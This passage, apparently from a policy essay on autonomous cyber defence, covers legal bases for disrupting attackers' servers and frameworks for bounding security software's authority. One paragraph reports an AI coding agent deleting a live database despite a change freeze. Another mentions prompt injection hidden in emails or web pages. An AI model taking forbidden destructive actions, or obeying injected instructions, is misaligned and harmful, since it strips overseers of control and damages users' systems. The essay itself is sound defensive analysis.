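3. The company receives written approval and direction, and only then may it act.
4. If the operation hits an American's computer or goes beyond its approved limits in some other way, the company must stop and report it.

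The memorandum encourages automation "to streamline Program elements" but still requires written approval for each action, so the programme cannot authorise a response within seconds to any attack, known or unknown. Companies act for the government and under its supervision, and the memorandum gives them no new right to strike back on their own account. The departments may demand a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that an AI agent could, at machine speed, exceed the approved limits and so lose the bond or expose the company to lawsuits.

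The programme's legal footing is uncertain. Chertoff (2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*) writes that the memorandum raises novel questions for participating companies. A memorandum cannot amend a statute, so the companies still have to account for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity of a law enforcement agency, but Cooley finds it unclear how far that exemption covers a company working for such an agency. Close federal supervision gives companies a fairly strong argument that they are covered, though they might have to win it in court. The exemption would not protect them abroad, since an American contract gives no immunity from another country's computer crime laws.

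The think tank CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) criticises the memorandum for leaving out details that will determine whether the effort works. The operating procedures were due by 11 October. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

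Separately, Congress may widen the role of contractors. They now supply tools to the US military, but only uniformed personnel may do the hacking, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). Breaking Defense reported in June that a Senate Armed Services Committee defence bill would create a pilot programme to test a larger role for contractors (*SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations*, 2026).

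Britain has no publicly known comparable programme. In a chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), Pia Hüsch and Charles Coventry consider how it might use private firms. They think the most plausible route is a tightly limited warrant that lets a company do something otherwise unlawful on the state's behalf. They also note that, because of secrecy rules, there is little public information about how British agencies use contractors now.

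### How the FBI deleted malware from private computers

For several years, the United States has used warrants to let the FBI remove malicious code from victims' computers. In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China exploited undisclosed flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email. They left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server through a web page. Microsoft released patches on 2 March that fixed the flaws but did not remove web shells already installed.

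Federal prosecutors in Houston applied for a warrant, supported by an FBI agent's sworn statement, and a magistrate judge approved it on 9 April. The warrant allowed the FBI to enter servers where it had found particular web shells, copy the web shells as evidence and send a command to delete them. The FBI did this on hundreds of servers. It did not patch them or search for other malware, so intruders could still have had access to some of them.

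The judge also let the FBI delay telling the owners. The Justice Department announced the operation on 13 April, and the FBI began emailing owners whose addresses were public and asking internet providers to contact the rest. The FBI had therefore deleted files from many owners' servers before they knew anything was wrong. Asking first would have been fairer, but most of the web shells that remained in April were on servers whose owners had missed weeks of public warnings.

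The second operation removed PlugX, malware used by a Chinese state-backed group called Mustang Panda. Sekoia, a French security company, had taken control of an internet address that infected computers contacted for instructions, and found that they would obey a command to delete the malware. French authorities led an international clean-up. In the United States, the Justice Department and the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania in August 2024, and the last expired in January 2025. The FBI tested the command to check that it would not disturb the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents, then used it on about 4,258 American computers and networks. Internet providers told the owners about the operation.

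In both cases someone outside the FBI decided whether the intrusion was justified, so these operations have a better claim to legitimacy than a company's own hack-back would. The judge could also set narrow limits because the FBI knew exactly what it wanted to delete.

That knowledge took time to gather. More than five weeks passed between Microsoft's patches and the web shell warrant, and nearly a year between Sekoia's discovery and the first PlugX warrant. A judge can approve a warrant by telephone, so an urgent application might take hours instead of weeks. But the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe particularly the place to be searched and the things to be seized, and nobody can describe an attack that has not yet appeared. A judge could perhaps let software delete PlugX from each newly infected machine within seconds, as a playbook would, but could not let it delete malware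 that nobody has yet identified.

### Japan's exception for urgent cases

Japan's "active cyber defence" law, passed in May 2025, lets specially designated police officers enter a server used for an attack and disable it. The officer must judge that serious harm to people's lives, health or property could follow if nobody acts. MacColl and colleagues cite the law's name as an example of how some states avoid calling such operations offensive.

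An officer normally needs approval from a new independent commission before acting on someone else's server. The prime minister appoints the commission's members with parliament's consent, and the commission also oversees the government's analysis of communications data under the same reform. If the server appears to be abroad, only national police officers may act, and they must consult the foreign minister first. If an exceptionally sophisticated and organised attack from abroad targets important systems, the prime minister can order the armed forces to respond alongside the police.

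When a case is too urgent to ask the commission first, the officer may act and notify it afterwards. This exception makes the Japanese law much better suited to unknown threats than the American warrants, because the officer has to recognise the danger but does not have to describe the malware to a judge. The power can therefore cover new kinds of attack.

It still cannot produce a response within seconds, because an officer has to make that judgement. A well-prepared officer might need a few minutes if the server is in Japan. A great many attacks come from servers abroad, and the consultation with the foreign minister that these require would probably take longer. The commission is also much less useful in these cases, because it can criticise a mistaken intrusion afterwards but cannot prevent it.

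The law takes effect in stages. The powers to enter and disable servers had to start by late November 2026, within 18 months of the law being promulgated on 23 May 2025. The government has until November 2027 to bring in the main provisions for collecting communications data, which are supposed to help the police find attackers' servers. Until those provisions take effect, officers may have the power to disable a server but less chance of finding it in time.

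### When the server is in another country

A judge in Houston or a commission in Tokyo can make an operation lawful under domestic law but cannot consent to it on behalf of the country where the server is located. A state that operates on servers abroad therefore also needs a legal basis in international law.

Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, uses the example of an imaginary program called Chaos, which defends the networks of state A. When computers in state B attack those networks and blocking the traffic doesn't stop the attack, Chaos traces the source and disrupts the computers in state B without human approval.

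Blocking raises no difficulty, because it takes effect only on A's own territory. The trouble starts when Chaos causes effects in B, because B has sovereignty, meaning supreme authority within its own territory. States disagree about how much interference violates it:

- France and Iran have taken positions which suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems is a violation.
- New Zealand does not count every unauthorised entry, or even every effect on its territory.
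- Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. In its view an operation is unlawful if it amounts to a use of force, or if it coerces another state in matters that state is free to decide.

Disabling a criminal's rented server could therefore be unlawful in the French view but lawful in the British one. But most states agree that an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage, injures people or undermines government functions.

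State A cannot excuse an accident by saying it did not intend what Chaos did. Haataja's example is Stuxnet, malware reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and also spread to computers in other countries, where it did no harm. If it had caused serious destruction there, Haataja argues, the states behind it would have been responsible for an unlawful use of force against those countries too, even without intending it. Only the rule against coercive intervention depends on intent.

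A response that would otherwise violate B's sovereignty needs a justification. Self-defence permits force only against an armed attack, which means something on the scale of a military strike. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* found that no state or international organisation had publicly classified any cyber operation as an armed attack. For nearly all attacks, the state has to rely on countermeasures or necessity as its justification.

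### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but is permitted because another state broke the law first. Only a state can take one, and only against the state responsible. The retailer could not justify its hack-back as a countermeasure, whatever it knew about the thieves.

The victim state must first establish that the attack was unlawful and that the other state was responsible for it. Technicians can often trace an attack to a particular computer, but a state is responsible for private hackers' actions only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Evidence of that link may come from an informer or an intercepted conversation, and attackers can plant false clues. If the victim state strikes a state that did nothing, it has itself broken the law, even if it acted in good faith.

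The victim state must then call on the responsible state to stop, and must also give notice of the planned countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer if the matter is urgent. The countermeasure must aim to end the wrong or obtain reparation, must be in proportion to the injury, and should be reversible as far as possible. It must not involve force, and it must end when the responsible state complies.

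These conditions are a problem for the American programme, which may target only groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly run by one. It assumes that a group is independent unless there is clear intelligence to the contrary. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding cyber capabilities against transnational crime* notes that this leaves room to target criminals who receive some state support. But if a gang is independent, its attack is not a state's wrongful act, and the United States cannot respond with a countermeasure unless the country where the gang operates has broken a duty of its own. To disrupt the gang's servers, the United States would otherwise need that country's consent, another justification, or a narrow view of sovereignty like Britain's.

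Necessity is the most likely alternative. A state may set aside an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest, such as its power supply, from a grave and imminent peril. The state does not need to know who is attacking, so necessity suits unknown threats better. But a state cannot invoke it if it contributed to the situation, or if its response would seriously harm another state's essential interests. Stroppa lists Japan among the few states that include necessity in their published positions on cyberspace.

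The table sets the main conditions beside Stroppa's view of what software can do.

| Condition | Countermeasure | Necessity | Can software judge it, in Stroppa's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state broke international law | required | not required | no |
| The target is the state responsible | required | not required | it can trace a computer, but not establish a state's responsibility |
| The victim has called on that state to stop | required | not required | a government has to do this first |
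| Notice and an offer to negotiate | required unless urgent | not required | it cannot judge the urgency |
| An essential interest is in grave and imminent peril | not required | required | unlikely |
| The response is proportionate | required | required | unlikely |

The third row matters a great deal for speed. Stroppa argues that urgency excuses a state from giving notice but not from first calling on the other state to stop, so a state might not be allowed to let software respond at once, even in an emergency. She acknowledges that some scholars doubt the call is obligatory. If they are right, a countermeasure could be much faster.

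### Whether software could make these judgements

Stroppa concludes that software can act alone only in retorsion, meaning responses that are unfriendly but lawful, such as slowing down hostile traffic or luring an intruder into a decoy system. These need no attribution or proportionality test. She also suggests that software might gain access to the attacker's network and leave that access unused while the government decides what to do. This is hard to accept, because under the French position the entry alone would probably violate sovereignty, so the response would no longer be retorsion.

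Haataja is more open than Stroppa to automation in principle, but nearly as cautious in practice. He argues that Chaos's response to an armed attack could be lawful self-defence if it was necessary and proportionate, and if state A had authorised Chaos to make the legal assessments and Chaos could make them correctly. He sees nothing in international law that forbids a state to use autonomous software, since the law is mostly concerned with effects. But he doubts that programmers can code in advance the judgements Chaos would have to make about whether diplomacy could still work and how tense relations were between the two states.

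Part of this scepticism is out of date. Stroppa, whose sources run only to 2023, writes that qualitative assessments "cannot be encoded into a computer program". Language models now routinely produce such assessments. A current model with access to intelligence reports could write a reasoned opinion on whether a response was proportionate, and might do it faster and more consistently than a tired official. But its opinion would depend on those reports, which would probably contain nothing about an attack that began a few seconds earlier.

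Better models also do not settle who has the authority to act. France holds that invoking necessity is a political decision that a state must make case by case. If so, a program would not be entitled to make that decision even if it always reached the same answer as the minister. Someone who favours automation could reply that a minister can decide in advance, as a security chief does when approving the isolation of laptops. This reply is strongest for countermeasures against a campaign already under way. A government could establish that state B was behind the campaign, call on B to stop, and then let software disable each new server that B's hackers started using, subject to limits on the damage.

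Advance authorisation works less well for the plea of necessity. A government can declare beforehand that the water supply is an essential interest, but it cannot know then that a particular peril will be grave and imminent, or that entering a foreign server will be the only way to stop it. The plea fails if blocking the traffic at home would be enough, and software would have to determine that during an unfamiliar attack.

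Haataja recommends that states that build such software anyway test it rigorously and build in limits, such as making it erase itself after a set period and restricting where it can spread. Those limits would reduce the damage from a mistake, but the state would still be responsible for it.

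## How limits can be set before an attack

Expiry dates and restricted reach are also sensible limits for software that never leaves its owner's network. An organisation has to set them beforehand because nobody has time to do so during an attack at machine speed. These limits form an action envelope, the set of actions, assets, times and durations within which software may act without first getting approval. The furniture retailer's envelope might read: "The software may isolate any office laptop, at any hour, for up to one hour, and no more than five laptops in one incident."

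Because this permission is tied to an action, it covers unknown attacks too. It also contains an escalation threshold, a measured condition (here, the sixth laptop) at which the software must stop and hand the decision to a person.

Four designs published in 2026 develop the idea much further. Yazdinejad and colleagues designed theirs for power grids, and Kang and colleagues adapted theirs from rules for self-driving cars. Ghanem proposes a rule for deciding which actions belong in the envelope, and Zeltser proposes a table for recording who allowed what. All four are proposals without results from a working security operations centre.

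### What the software may touch

The simplest way to set limits in advance is to write two lists. In the design by Yazdinejad and colleagues, an operator lists the responses that software may carry out alone, such as isolating part of a network or limiting its traffic. A second list covers what the software must not alter without emergency authority, such as the protection relays in their substation example. Each action also has a time limit that only a person can extend, so software could not keep renewing a one-hour isolation until a system had been offline for two days.

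Two lists can't easily express a permission that depends on circumstances. Isolating a server may be reasonable in an ordinary week and harmful during a data migration. Kang and colleagues deal with this by borrowing the "operational design domain", which for a self-driving car is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as dry motorways. Their security version is:

**authorised scope ⊆ assets × times × data × responses**

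The multiplication signs stand for every possible combination of the four, and ⊆ means that the organisation authorises only some of them. Three kinds of asset, two kinds of time, two levels of data sensitivity and four responses would give 48 combinations. An organisation might authorise "office laptop, normal hours, internal data, isolate" and leave out the same response on the payment server. The paper gives a sample policy for a company:

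| | Software may act alone | Software may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | non-production machines, sandboxed accounts | production accounts, customer-facing services |
| Times | supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | maintenance, migrations, new releases, change freezes |
| Data | public, internal or of low sensitivity | sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | observe, alert, slow down, isolate one machine | revoke credentials across the organisation, change policies that affect several customers |

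Zeltser sorts actions by type instead: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. A change counts as a Write only if the software can reverse all of it in the same system, using the authority it already has; otherwise it is a Delete. Isolating a laptop is a Write, because the software can reconnect it. Quarantining a file is a Delete, because getting the file back depends on a saved copy that the product discards after some days. Stopping a suspicious program is also a Delete, because it wipes the program's memory, which may hold the only evidence of the attack. Keeping backups doesn't turn a Delete into a Write, because a backup may turn out to be misconfigured when it is needed.

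This is a strict test of whether the software can undo a change, but it does not account for harm done before the change is undone. For example, isolating the hospital server that carries blood-test results also counts as a Write.

### How much freedom each action gets

Zeltser handles that difference by setting a level of autonomy for each type of action in each piece of work. The level depends on how much damage a mistake could do and whether someone could undo it before the damage spreads. The five levels run from L0, where AI plays no part, to L4, where it acts alone and a person audits it later. At L2 a person approves each action, and at L3 the software acts within set limits while a person handles the exceptions. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority.

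Ghanem has five similar levels and chooses between them by the five criteria mentioned earlier: consequence, reversibility, urgency, verifiability and exposure to manipulation. Urgency is a ratio:

**time available for the decision ÷ time a competent person needs to review it**

In the ransomware example that left 27 minutes to decide, an analyst who needs ten minutes has a ratio of 2.7 and can approve the action in time. A manager who needs 40 minutes has a ratio of about 0.7. When the ratio is below one, nobody can approve the action in time, so the organisation must either include it in the envelope or do without it.

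An action is verifiable if a check exists that does not rely on the acting software's own judgement. The main parts of the rule are:

- Software may act alone within limits if the action is easy to undo or to verify, and a person would be too slow.
- A person must approve the action if its consequences are serious or it is hard to undo, and there is time for a proper review.
- Software may only advise if nobody can verify its judgement and either the consequences are serious or an opponent could influence what it sees.
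- Only people may change the envelope.

Kang and colleagues use four control states, and the software can move between them while it runs. Three of them correspond to the advisory, reversible and high-impact tiers described earlier. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and must review them afterwards. In the fourth state, halt, the software stops and keeps only minimal authority.

The defence software can change state after an alarm, an override or a failed check on a software update. In the sample policy, for instance, it switches to giving advice only when its information about planned changes is missing or out of date. Operators must also have at least two independent ways to halt it, so that they can still stop it if one fails.

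### When the software must hand over

Yazdinejad and colleagues give a formula for the moment at which software must involve a person:

**escalate if t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX**

Here *t* appears to be how long the software has been acting, and *T* is the time limit. Confidence is the software's estimate of how likely the attack is to be real, risk is the harm its response might do, and externality is the effect on other organisations. The operator sets a limit (τ) for each. The formula joins the conditions with "or", so if any one limit is breached, the software must request authorisation or switch to a more restricted mode.

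Suppose the retailer sets a maximum of 60 minutes, a minimum of 90 per cent confidence, a maximum of £10,000 in likely disruption, and allows no effect on outsiders. The software has isolated a laptop for 20 minutes, is 95 per cent confident, and risks £200 of lost work, so it may continue. If its confidence were 30 per cent, it would have to escalate, even if nothing else changed.

The paper proposes judging the limits by how often software escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should, but it does not suggest values. Decoys that mislead an intruder appear in both its list of triggers and its list of permitted actions, so an operator who copied the design would have to decide which to treat them as.

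Kang and colleagues include an exception that temporarily widens the software's authority. If there are strong signs of severe ransomware and a fresh attestation (presumably a recent check that the systems involved are trustworthy), the software may isolate production machines that it would normally have to leave alone. This makes the limits much less rigid in a crisis. The exception helps less against an unknown threat, because someone must decide beforehand which signs count as severe, and a new kind of attack may show none of them until late.

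The paper also turns human supervision into a number, the override probability:

**P = probability that a qualified person overrides the action within the allowed time, given the control state and the moment**

An organisation would estimate *P*, the probability that staff intervene in time, from records of how quickly they acknowledged earlier alerts, whether the override controls were working, and who was on call. If staff succeeded in 45 of 50 weekday drills but only 10 of 50 at night, *P* would be 0.9 by day and 0.2 by night. A company with these results that claims to have a person on the loop at all hours would have to explain the low night-time figure.

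The right time limit depends on the action, and the paper doesn't set one. If software wrongly isolates a laptop in a millisecond, a person can still prevent most of the harm by reconnecting it five minutes later. But if the software permanently deletes a file, a person can't undo that within any time limit.

### Who is responsible for the limits, and when they lapse

An envelope can go out of date without anyone noticing. Zeltser's table therefore records, for each kind of work, an accountable person, a gate (the point at which someone can approve, stop or reverse an action), the risk that remains, the events that should reopen the decision, and an expiry date.

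In the sample row for isolating machines, the manager of the security operations centre is accountable. An analyst approves each isolation, but only the head of incident response may approve isolating a server or more than five workstations. After three months of accurate isolations, the manager may let the software isolate up to five workstations by itself when a detection is highly reliable.

When a row expires, any action above L2 needs a person's approval until the accountable person renews the permission. Even reading data needs approval. Zeltser wants this to be inconvenient, so that people renew promptly or withdraw the permission. For automated defence, waiting for approval could be harmful. If the row expires on a Friday while the manager is on holiday and ransomware arrives on Saturday night, someone will have to wake up and approve the response. Expiry is still better than permanent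 permission, but a company should have a deputy who can renew the permission.

Kang and colleagues ask for more evidence than a table. Their "mitigation safe harbor" has seven conditions, and an organisation must meet all of them:

1. It has written down the authorised scope, with version numbers and a list of forbidden actions.
2. It authorises high-impact actions in advance and has people available to review them within a set time.
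3. Independent evaluators have tested the software with staged attacks and in shadow mode, within the declared scope.
4. Its logs record what the software received, decided and did, and reveal any tampering.
5. It installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. It has several ways to override the software, and regularly rehearses overrides and rollbacks.
7. It reports incidents to the relevant registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

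Meeting these conditions provides evidence that the organisation took care but, despite the name, gives no legal immunity. The fifth condition is risky unless the vendor releases updates in stages, which CrowdStrike did not do with its faulty July 2024 file.

The last part of the framework is a formula for how strongly an incident points to the organisation that deployed the software:

**L = α × (1 if the action was outside the scope, otherwise 0) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if a safe-harbour condition failed, otherwise 0)**

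*L* is a measure of accountability, and has nothing to do with the financial loss that the same letter stood for earlier. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. With illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the results are:

| Incident | L |
|---|---|
| Inside the scope, by day (*P* = 0.9), all conditions met | 0.03 |
| Inside the scope, at night (*P* = 0.2), all conditions met | 0.24 |
| Outside the scope, by day, all conditions met | 0.53 |
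| Outside the scope, at night, a condition failed | 0.94 |

The formula is useful as a checklist because investigators can look up each term in a document or a log. It is a crude measure because it treats an action slightly outside the scope the same as one far outside it, and leaves out the amount of harm. It also scores only actions that software took, so a company that authorised almost nothing, and lost its network while the software waited for approval, would have no action to score.

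### A false ransomware alarm

Kang and colleagues try out the framework on two invented incidents. One is the lockout caused by drifting clocks, described earlier. The other resembles the weekend migration that an IT department forgot to mention to the security team. Security software detects somebody renaming files in bulk on an important application server, so it disconnects the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that runs the server's programs. But the renaming was part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service.

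The authors then go through the incident in five steps:

1. They identify the control state as the reversible one.
2. They find the action outside the authorised scope, because the software had no information about the migration.
3. They look at what each party had the authority and the duty to do, and what evidence it kept. The organisation had not connected its calendar of planned changes to the software. The vendor had not tested well enough how the software would react to unusual but legitimate activity. The infrastructure provider had a duty to deliver reliable logs.
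4. They check the safe-harbour evidence. The logs were complete, a person could override the software in time, and the rollback worked, but they still suspend the safe harbour for the playbook involved.
5. They propose remedies. Without current information about planned changes, the software should only advise. It should need two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything, and it should lose its authority if it repeatedly makes the same mistake on the same kind of asset.

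In the formula, the first term counts fully against the organisation and the others stay small. This is fair, because the organisation could most easily have prevented the mistake. The classification in the first step is harder to accept, because the software froze the account of an important program, which is the paper's own example of a high-impact action. Under the high-impact rules, the organisation would have needed formal authorisation and two people's approval for some of these actions. If the paper that sets out the framework can put an action in the wrong class, busy security staff will do so too.

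Waiting for a second sign is also risky, because in a real attack of a new kind, that sign may come after the files are gone.

The evaluation consists of these two scenarios, with no measurements. The paper acknowledges that the passes and failures follow from the details it assumed, and that organisations would have to calibrate the thresholds and weights on their own data. Nobody yet knows how many false blocks the framework would prevent, or how many real attacks it would let through.

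### One unknown attack under four designs

The designs look similar until a new attack arrives. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a laptop in the retailer's marketing department starts contacting other machines in a way that no signature or playbook describes, and then the payment server does the same. Past alarms with this score were correct 30 per cent of the time. A real attack would do serious harm in 30 minutes, but the manager on call needs 40 minutes to log in and decide. The laptop holds no sensitive data, and the retailer has approved Sunday nights as a quiet period.

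| Design | Isolate the laptop for an hour | Isolate the payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Yazdinejad and colleagues, with a 90 per cent confidence limit | ask a person | ask a person |
| Kang and colleagues, sample policy | act at once | ask two people |
| Ghanem | act at once, or only advise | ask a person, or do nothing |
| Zeltser, sample row | ask an analyst | ask the head of incident response |

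Under the sample policy of Kang and colleagues, the software isolates the laptop without having to identify the attack, because permission depends on the action and its target. This is safe because the response is mild and reversible. If the alarm is false, someone may have to reconnect the laptop.

Under the first design, the case goes to the manager because confidence is low, and the manager decides ten minutes too late. Zeltser's sample row leads to the same result, even after the software has qualified to isolate workstations, because it may do so only for highly reliable detections. New attacks usually produce uncertain alarms, so a general rule that low confidence requires a person prevents the software from responding quickly to unknown threats. The fallback mode of Yazdinejad and colleagues could reduce the damage if it let the software slow the laptop's connections while the manager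 logged in.

Under Ghanem's rule, the software may isolate the laptop because isolation is easy to undo and a person would be too slow. But the same rule limits the software to giving advice, because nobody can verify its judgement of an unfamiliar attack and an opponent could influence the data it receives. The rule includes no order of precedence for these conditions. In Ghanem's examples, software may isolate even a production machine if someone has tested its automatic restoration, which suggests that reversibility should take precedence.

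A better approach is to require different levels of confidence for different actions. With the illustrative costs used earlier, isolating a laptop is worthwhile if the threat has more than a 0.4 per cent chance of being real, so 30 per cent is ample. The threshold for the payment server was 25 per cent, which includes the cost of disruption whether or not the attack is real. On those figures, the retailer should let the software isolate the server too, because waiting has an expected cost of £600,000 (30 per cent of £2 million) and isolating it costs £500,000.

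None of the four designs would allow that with these settings. Keeping the decision with a person costs an extra £100,000, which a retailer unsure of its estimates could reasonably pay. If the shops that depend on the server stand to lose another £1.5 million, isolating it automatically is no longer worthwhile.

If the confidence threshold is low, the number of actions also needs a cap. The network in the earlier example produced about 2,100 alarms a day, and all of them would pass a 0.4 per cent threshold. If the system isolated a laptop for each alarm, a help desk that reconnects 20 an hour could restore only 480 a day.

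For important machines, an organisation can prepare milder responses in advance. The retailer could let the software cut the payment server off from office laptops but leave its connection to the card processor open. Shops could then keep taking payments, so the software could act on much weaker evidence. This response would not help against an attack that arrived through the card processor.

### Limits that software cannot ignore

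Software can exceed a limit that is written as an instruction but not enforced. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database although its user had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

Enforcing a limit usually means taking permissions away from the agent. If a person must approve each permanent deletion, Zeltser advises removing the agent's permission to delete and having the email product hold each request for approval. Few products, however, can hold one type of action while letting another through. If neither the product nor a manual check can enforce a limit, the organisation should reduce the agent's authority to a level it can enforce.

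An agent that does several jobs should have a separate account for each, because with a single account its broadest permission would apply to everything it does. It also must not gain authority by asking another agent to do what it is not allowed to do itself.

An article for the Modern War Institute recommends putting the authorisation check outside the AI model, at the point where the action takes effect. An attacker who gets the model to treat an action as allowed must still get past a separate control. The article also recommends that the system abort a high-stakes action if authorisation does not arrive in time. That is a good default for a missile strike, one of the article's main concerns. In network defence, aborting leaves the intruder free to continue, so the default should depend on whether a wrong action or a delay would do more harm.

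### How North American power grids approve automatic protection

Power companies have for years handled a similar problem with remedial action schemes, which detect certain conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a power station or some customers. Suppose two lines carry electricity from a power station to a city, and neither can carry all of it alone. If one line fails, the scheme cuts the station's output before the other line overloads.

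NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out the rules, known as PRC-012-2. NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid. The process works like this:

1. Before switching on a new scheme, its owner sends the design to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area.
2. The coordinator normally has four months to review it. The owner must resolve every problem the coordinator finds before using the scheme.
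3. At least every five years, a planning body checks that the scheme still does its job and does not interfere with others.
4. Whenever the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. If the owner reports a fault, a plan to correct it is due within six months.
5. The owner tests the scheme at least every six years, or every 12 years if a failure could do only limited damage.

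NERC gave the review to the coordinator because the coordinator has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. Owners sometimes install these schemes to save money, and may not see the risk to their neighbours.

The standard also requires that if one faulty component accidentally sets off a scheme, the grid remains stable, failures do not spread from one part to the next, and voltages and equipment stay within their limits. A scheme is exempt if the coordinator agrees that it could not cause a widespread failure by operating wrongly or failing to operate.

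This test is the most useful part of the standard for unknown threats, because the effect of an accidental operation does not depend on what the scheme was meant to stop. That holds even though a remedial action scheme is closer to a playbook, in that it responds to conditions engineers chose in advance. The retailer can apply the same test to its software. If the software isolated five laptops at noon on a Monday for no reason, the retailer would lose about £1,000 of work. If that loss is acceptable, the retailer can permit the action against any threat, including one that nobody has imagined.

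The rules have a short record so far. Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, lists version 2 as current in August 2026, with no replacement scheduled. That version took effect in January 2021, so the first five-year evaluations of existing schemes were not due until January 2026, and most schemes have until January 2027 for their first test.

The US energy regulator, FERC, would not approve an earlier version because it left regional bodies to write the criteria later. The four designs for network defence also leave many of their thresholds blank. Ghanem accepts that leaving them blank makes a framework easier to adopt but organisations hard to compare.

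### Limits that an opponent can exploit

NERC's test assumes that one component goes wrong. But a network attacker, unlike a storm, may study the equipment's settings, and might interfere with several components at once or deliberately provoke every response the software is allowed to make. It is safer to assume that the software will take all its permitted actions together, at the worst possible time.

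An attacker can also use up a cap on automated actions. If the software may isolate five laptops per incident, an intruder who knows this could make five harmless laptops look infected and then attack from a sixth. Keeping the cap secret helps a little, but it helps more to have the software call a person after the third isolation, while it can still isolate two more laptops on its own.

Attackers can also target the controls. Kang and colleagues want the most powerful systems to send their logs through a one-way channel, so that an intruder who takes over the software cannot rewrite the logs. Zeltser warns that attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. If an agent reads such material, a person should approve any action that would be damaging or hard to reverse, or the agent should have much tighter limits.

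Computer networks also change faster than power grids. A review every five years would miss most changes to an office network, and a four-month review of every detection update would leave defenders exposed while they waited. NERC does not require a new review when an owner only adjusts the level at which a scheme prepares to act, such as from 500 to 450 megawatts. The same exemption would be risky for security software, because changing a threshold can multiply the number of false blocks.

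An organisation could have outsiders review the permitted actions, their targets and the caps, while letting the detection rules change as often as necessary. For this to work, a separate control must enforce the caps, so that a faulty detection rule cannot exceed them.

Companies have no equivalent of the reliability coordinator. The nearest requirement in the four designs is the independent evaluation that Kang and colleagues want, but it covers one organisation's software at a time. Thousands of companies may run the same product with the same default limits, and a review at one of them cannot show what would happen if the software made the same mistake at all of them at once.

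## Whether a tested record of good decisions can justify authority

An organisation can limit what its software may do and still not know whether to trust the software within those limits. Morley's answer is "earned autonomy". Before the software may block anything, it has to show, on the network it will defend, that its decisions would have been right. The framework has seven components:

1. The operator grants authority for one class of abuse at a time, such as password guessing or one type of flood. Authority over one class gives none over another.
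2. The software first runs in shadow mode on live traffic.
3. It logs every decision, with what triggered it, what the software would have done and what would have followed.
4. People review a varied sample of the log and judge whether those actions would have been correct.
5. The operator sets a threshold, such as a maximum false-alarm rate. If the software doesn't meet it, blocking does not start, and nobody may make an exception.
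6. The rehearsal continues after blocking begins, and the software loses its authority automatically if its performance drops.
7. The software logs and explains each block, and the operator has a way to correct mistakes.

IBSR (Inline Block Simulation Report) decides what to block, and a separate program, Guard, only carries out the blocks. IBSR trains on simulated attacks, learns what is normal on the real network, and then makes decisions for people to review. Guard may act on those decisions only once the record passes the threshold, so IBSR can build up a record for months without being able to block anyone. Separating the two programs offers less protection after that, because Guard carries out wrong decisions as quickly as right ones.

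The released software does much less than the program in the paper. NullRabbit's *Validating Inline Enforcement with XDP* explains that IBSR counts packets by source address, destination port and connection flags, without inspecting their contents. The same document describes Guard as future work that would run rules people had already approved, which is closer to a playbook than to the paper's program.

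Morley also considers it "negligent" for operators to keep requiring approval if the log shows that the software would have stopped attacks that succeeded while people were deciding. In a later article, NullRabbit Labs calls earned autonomy "the only responsible position" for such threats.

### The argument in four premises

Morley's argument depends on four premises:

1. Some attacks do their harm before a person can approve a response.
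2. Shadow mode can show how reliable the software's decisions are.
3. Software that was reliable on past traffic will also be reliable against new attacks.
4. If the software is reliable enough, the operator is entitled to let it act alone.

The first is true of fast worms and some thefts. It matters less often than Morley suggests, since he cites an estimate that organisations take 180 to 200 days on average to identify a breach.

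A critic can also accept the first premise and conclude that an action envelope is enough, even without proof that the software recognises attacks. Morley could reply that somebody still needs to know how often the software would wrongly isolate laptops, and that a rehearsal is the way to find out. That is a good reply, but it depends on how much a rehearsal can measure.

### What a shadow-mode record can show

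To illustrate the evidence an operator might receive, Morley imagines a 30-day record for one class of abuse. The software evaluated 847,000 events with 99.7 per cent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.02 per cent. If nearly all the events were harmless, that means:

**847,000 × 0.02% = about 169 false blocks**

**847,000 × 0.3% = about 2,541 wrong decisions**

The software would make between five and six false blocks a day, which many operators could tolerate. But every wrong decision is either a false block or a missed attack, so the other 2,372 or so wrong decisions must be missed attacks. Morley's figures don't include the total number of attacks, so they don't show whether this is a good result.

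| Attacks among the 847,000 events | Attacks caught | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 53% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 99.8% |

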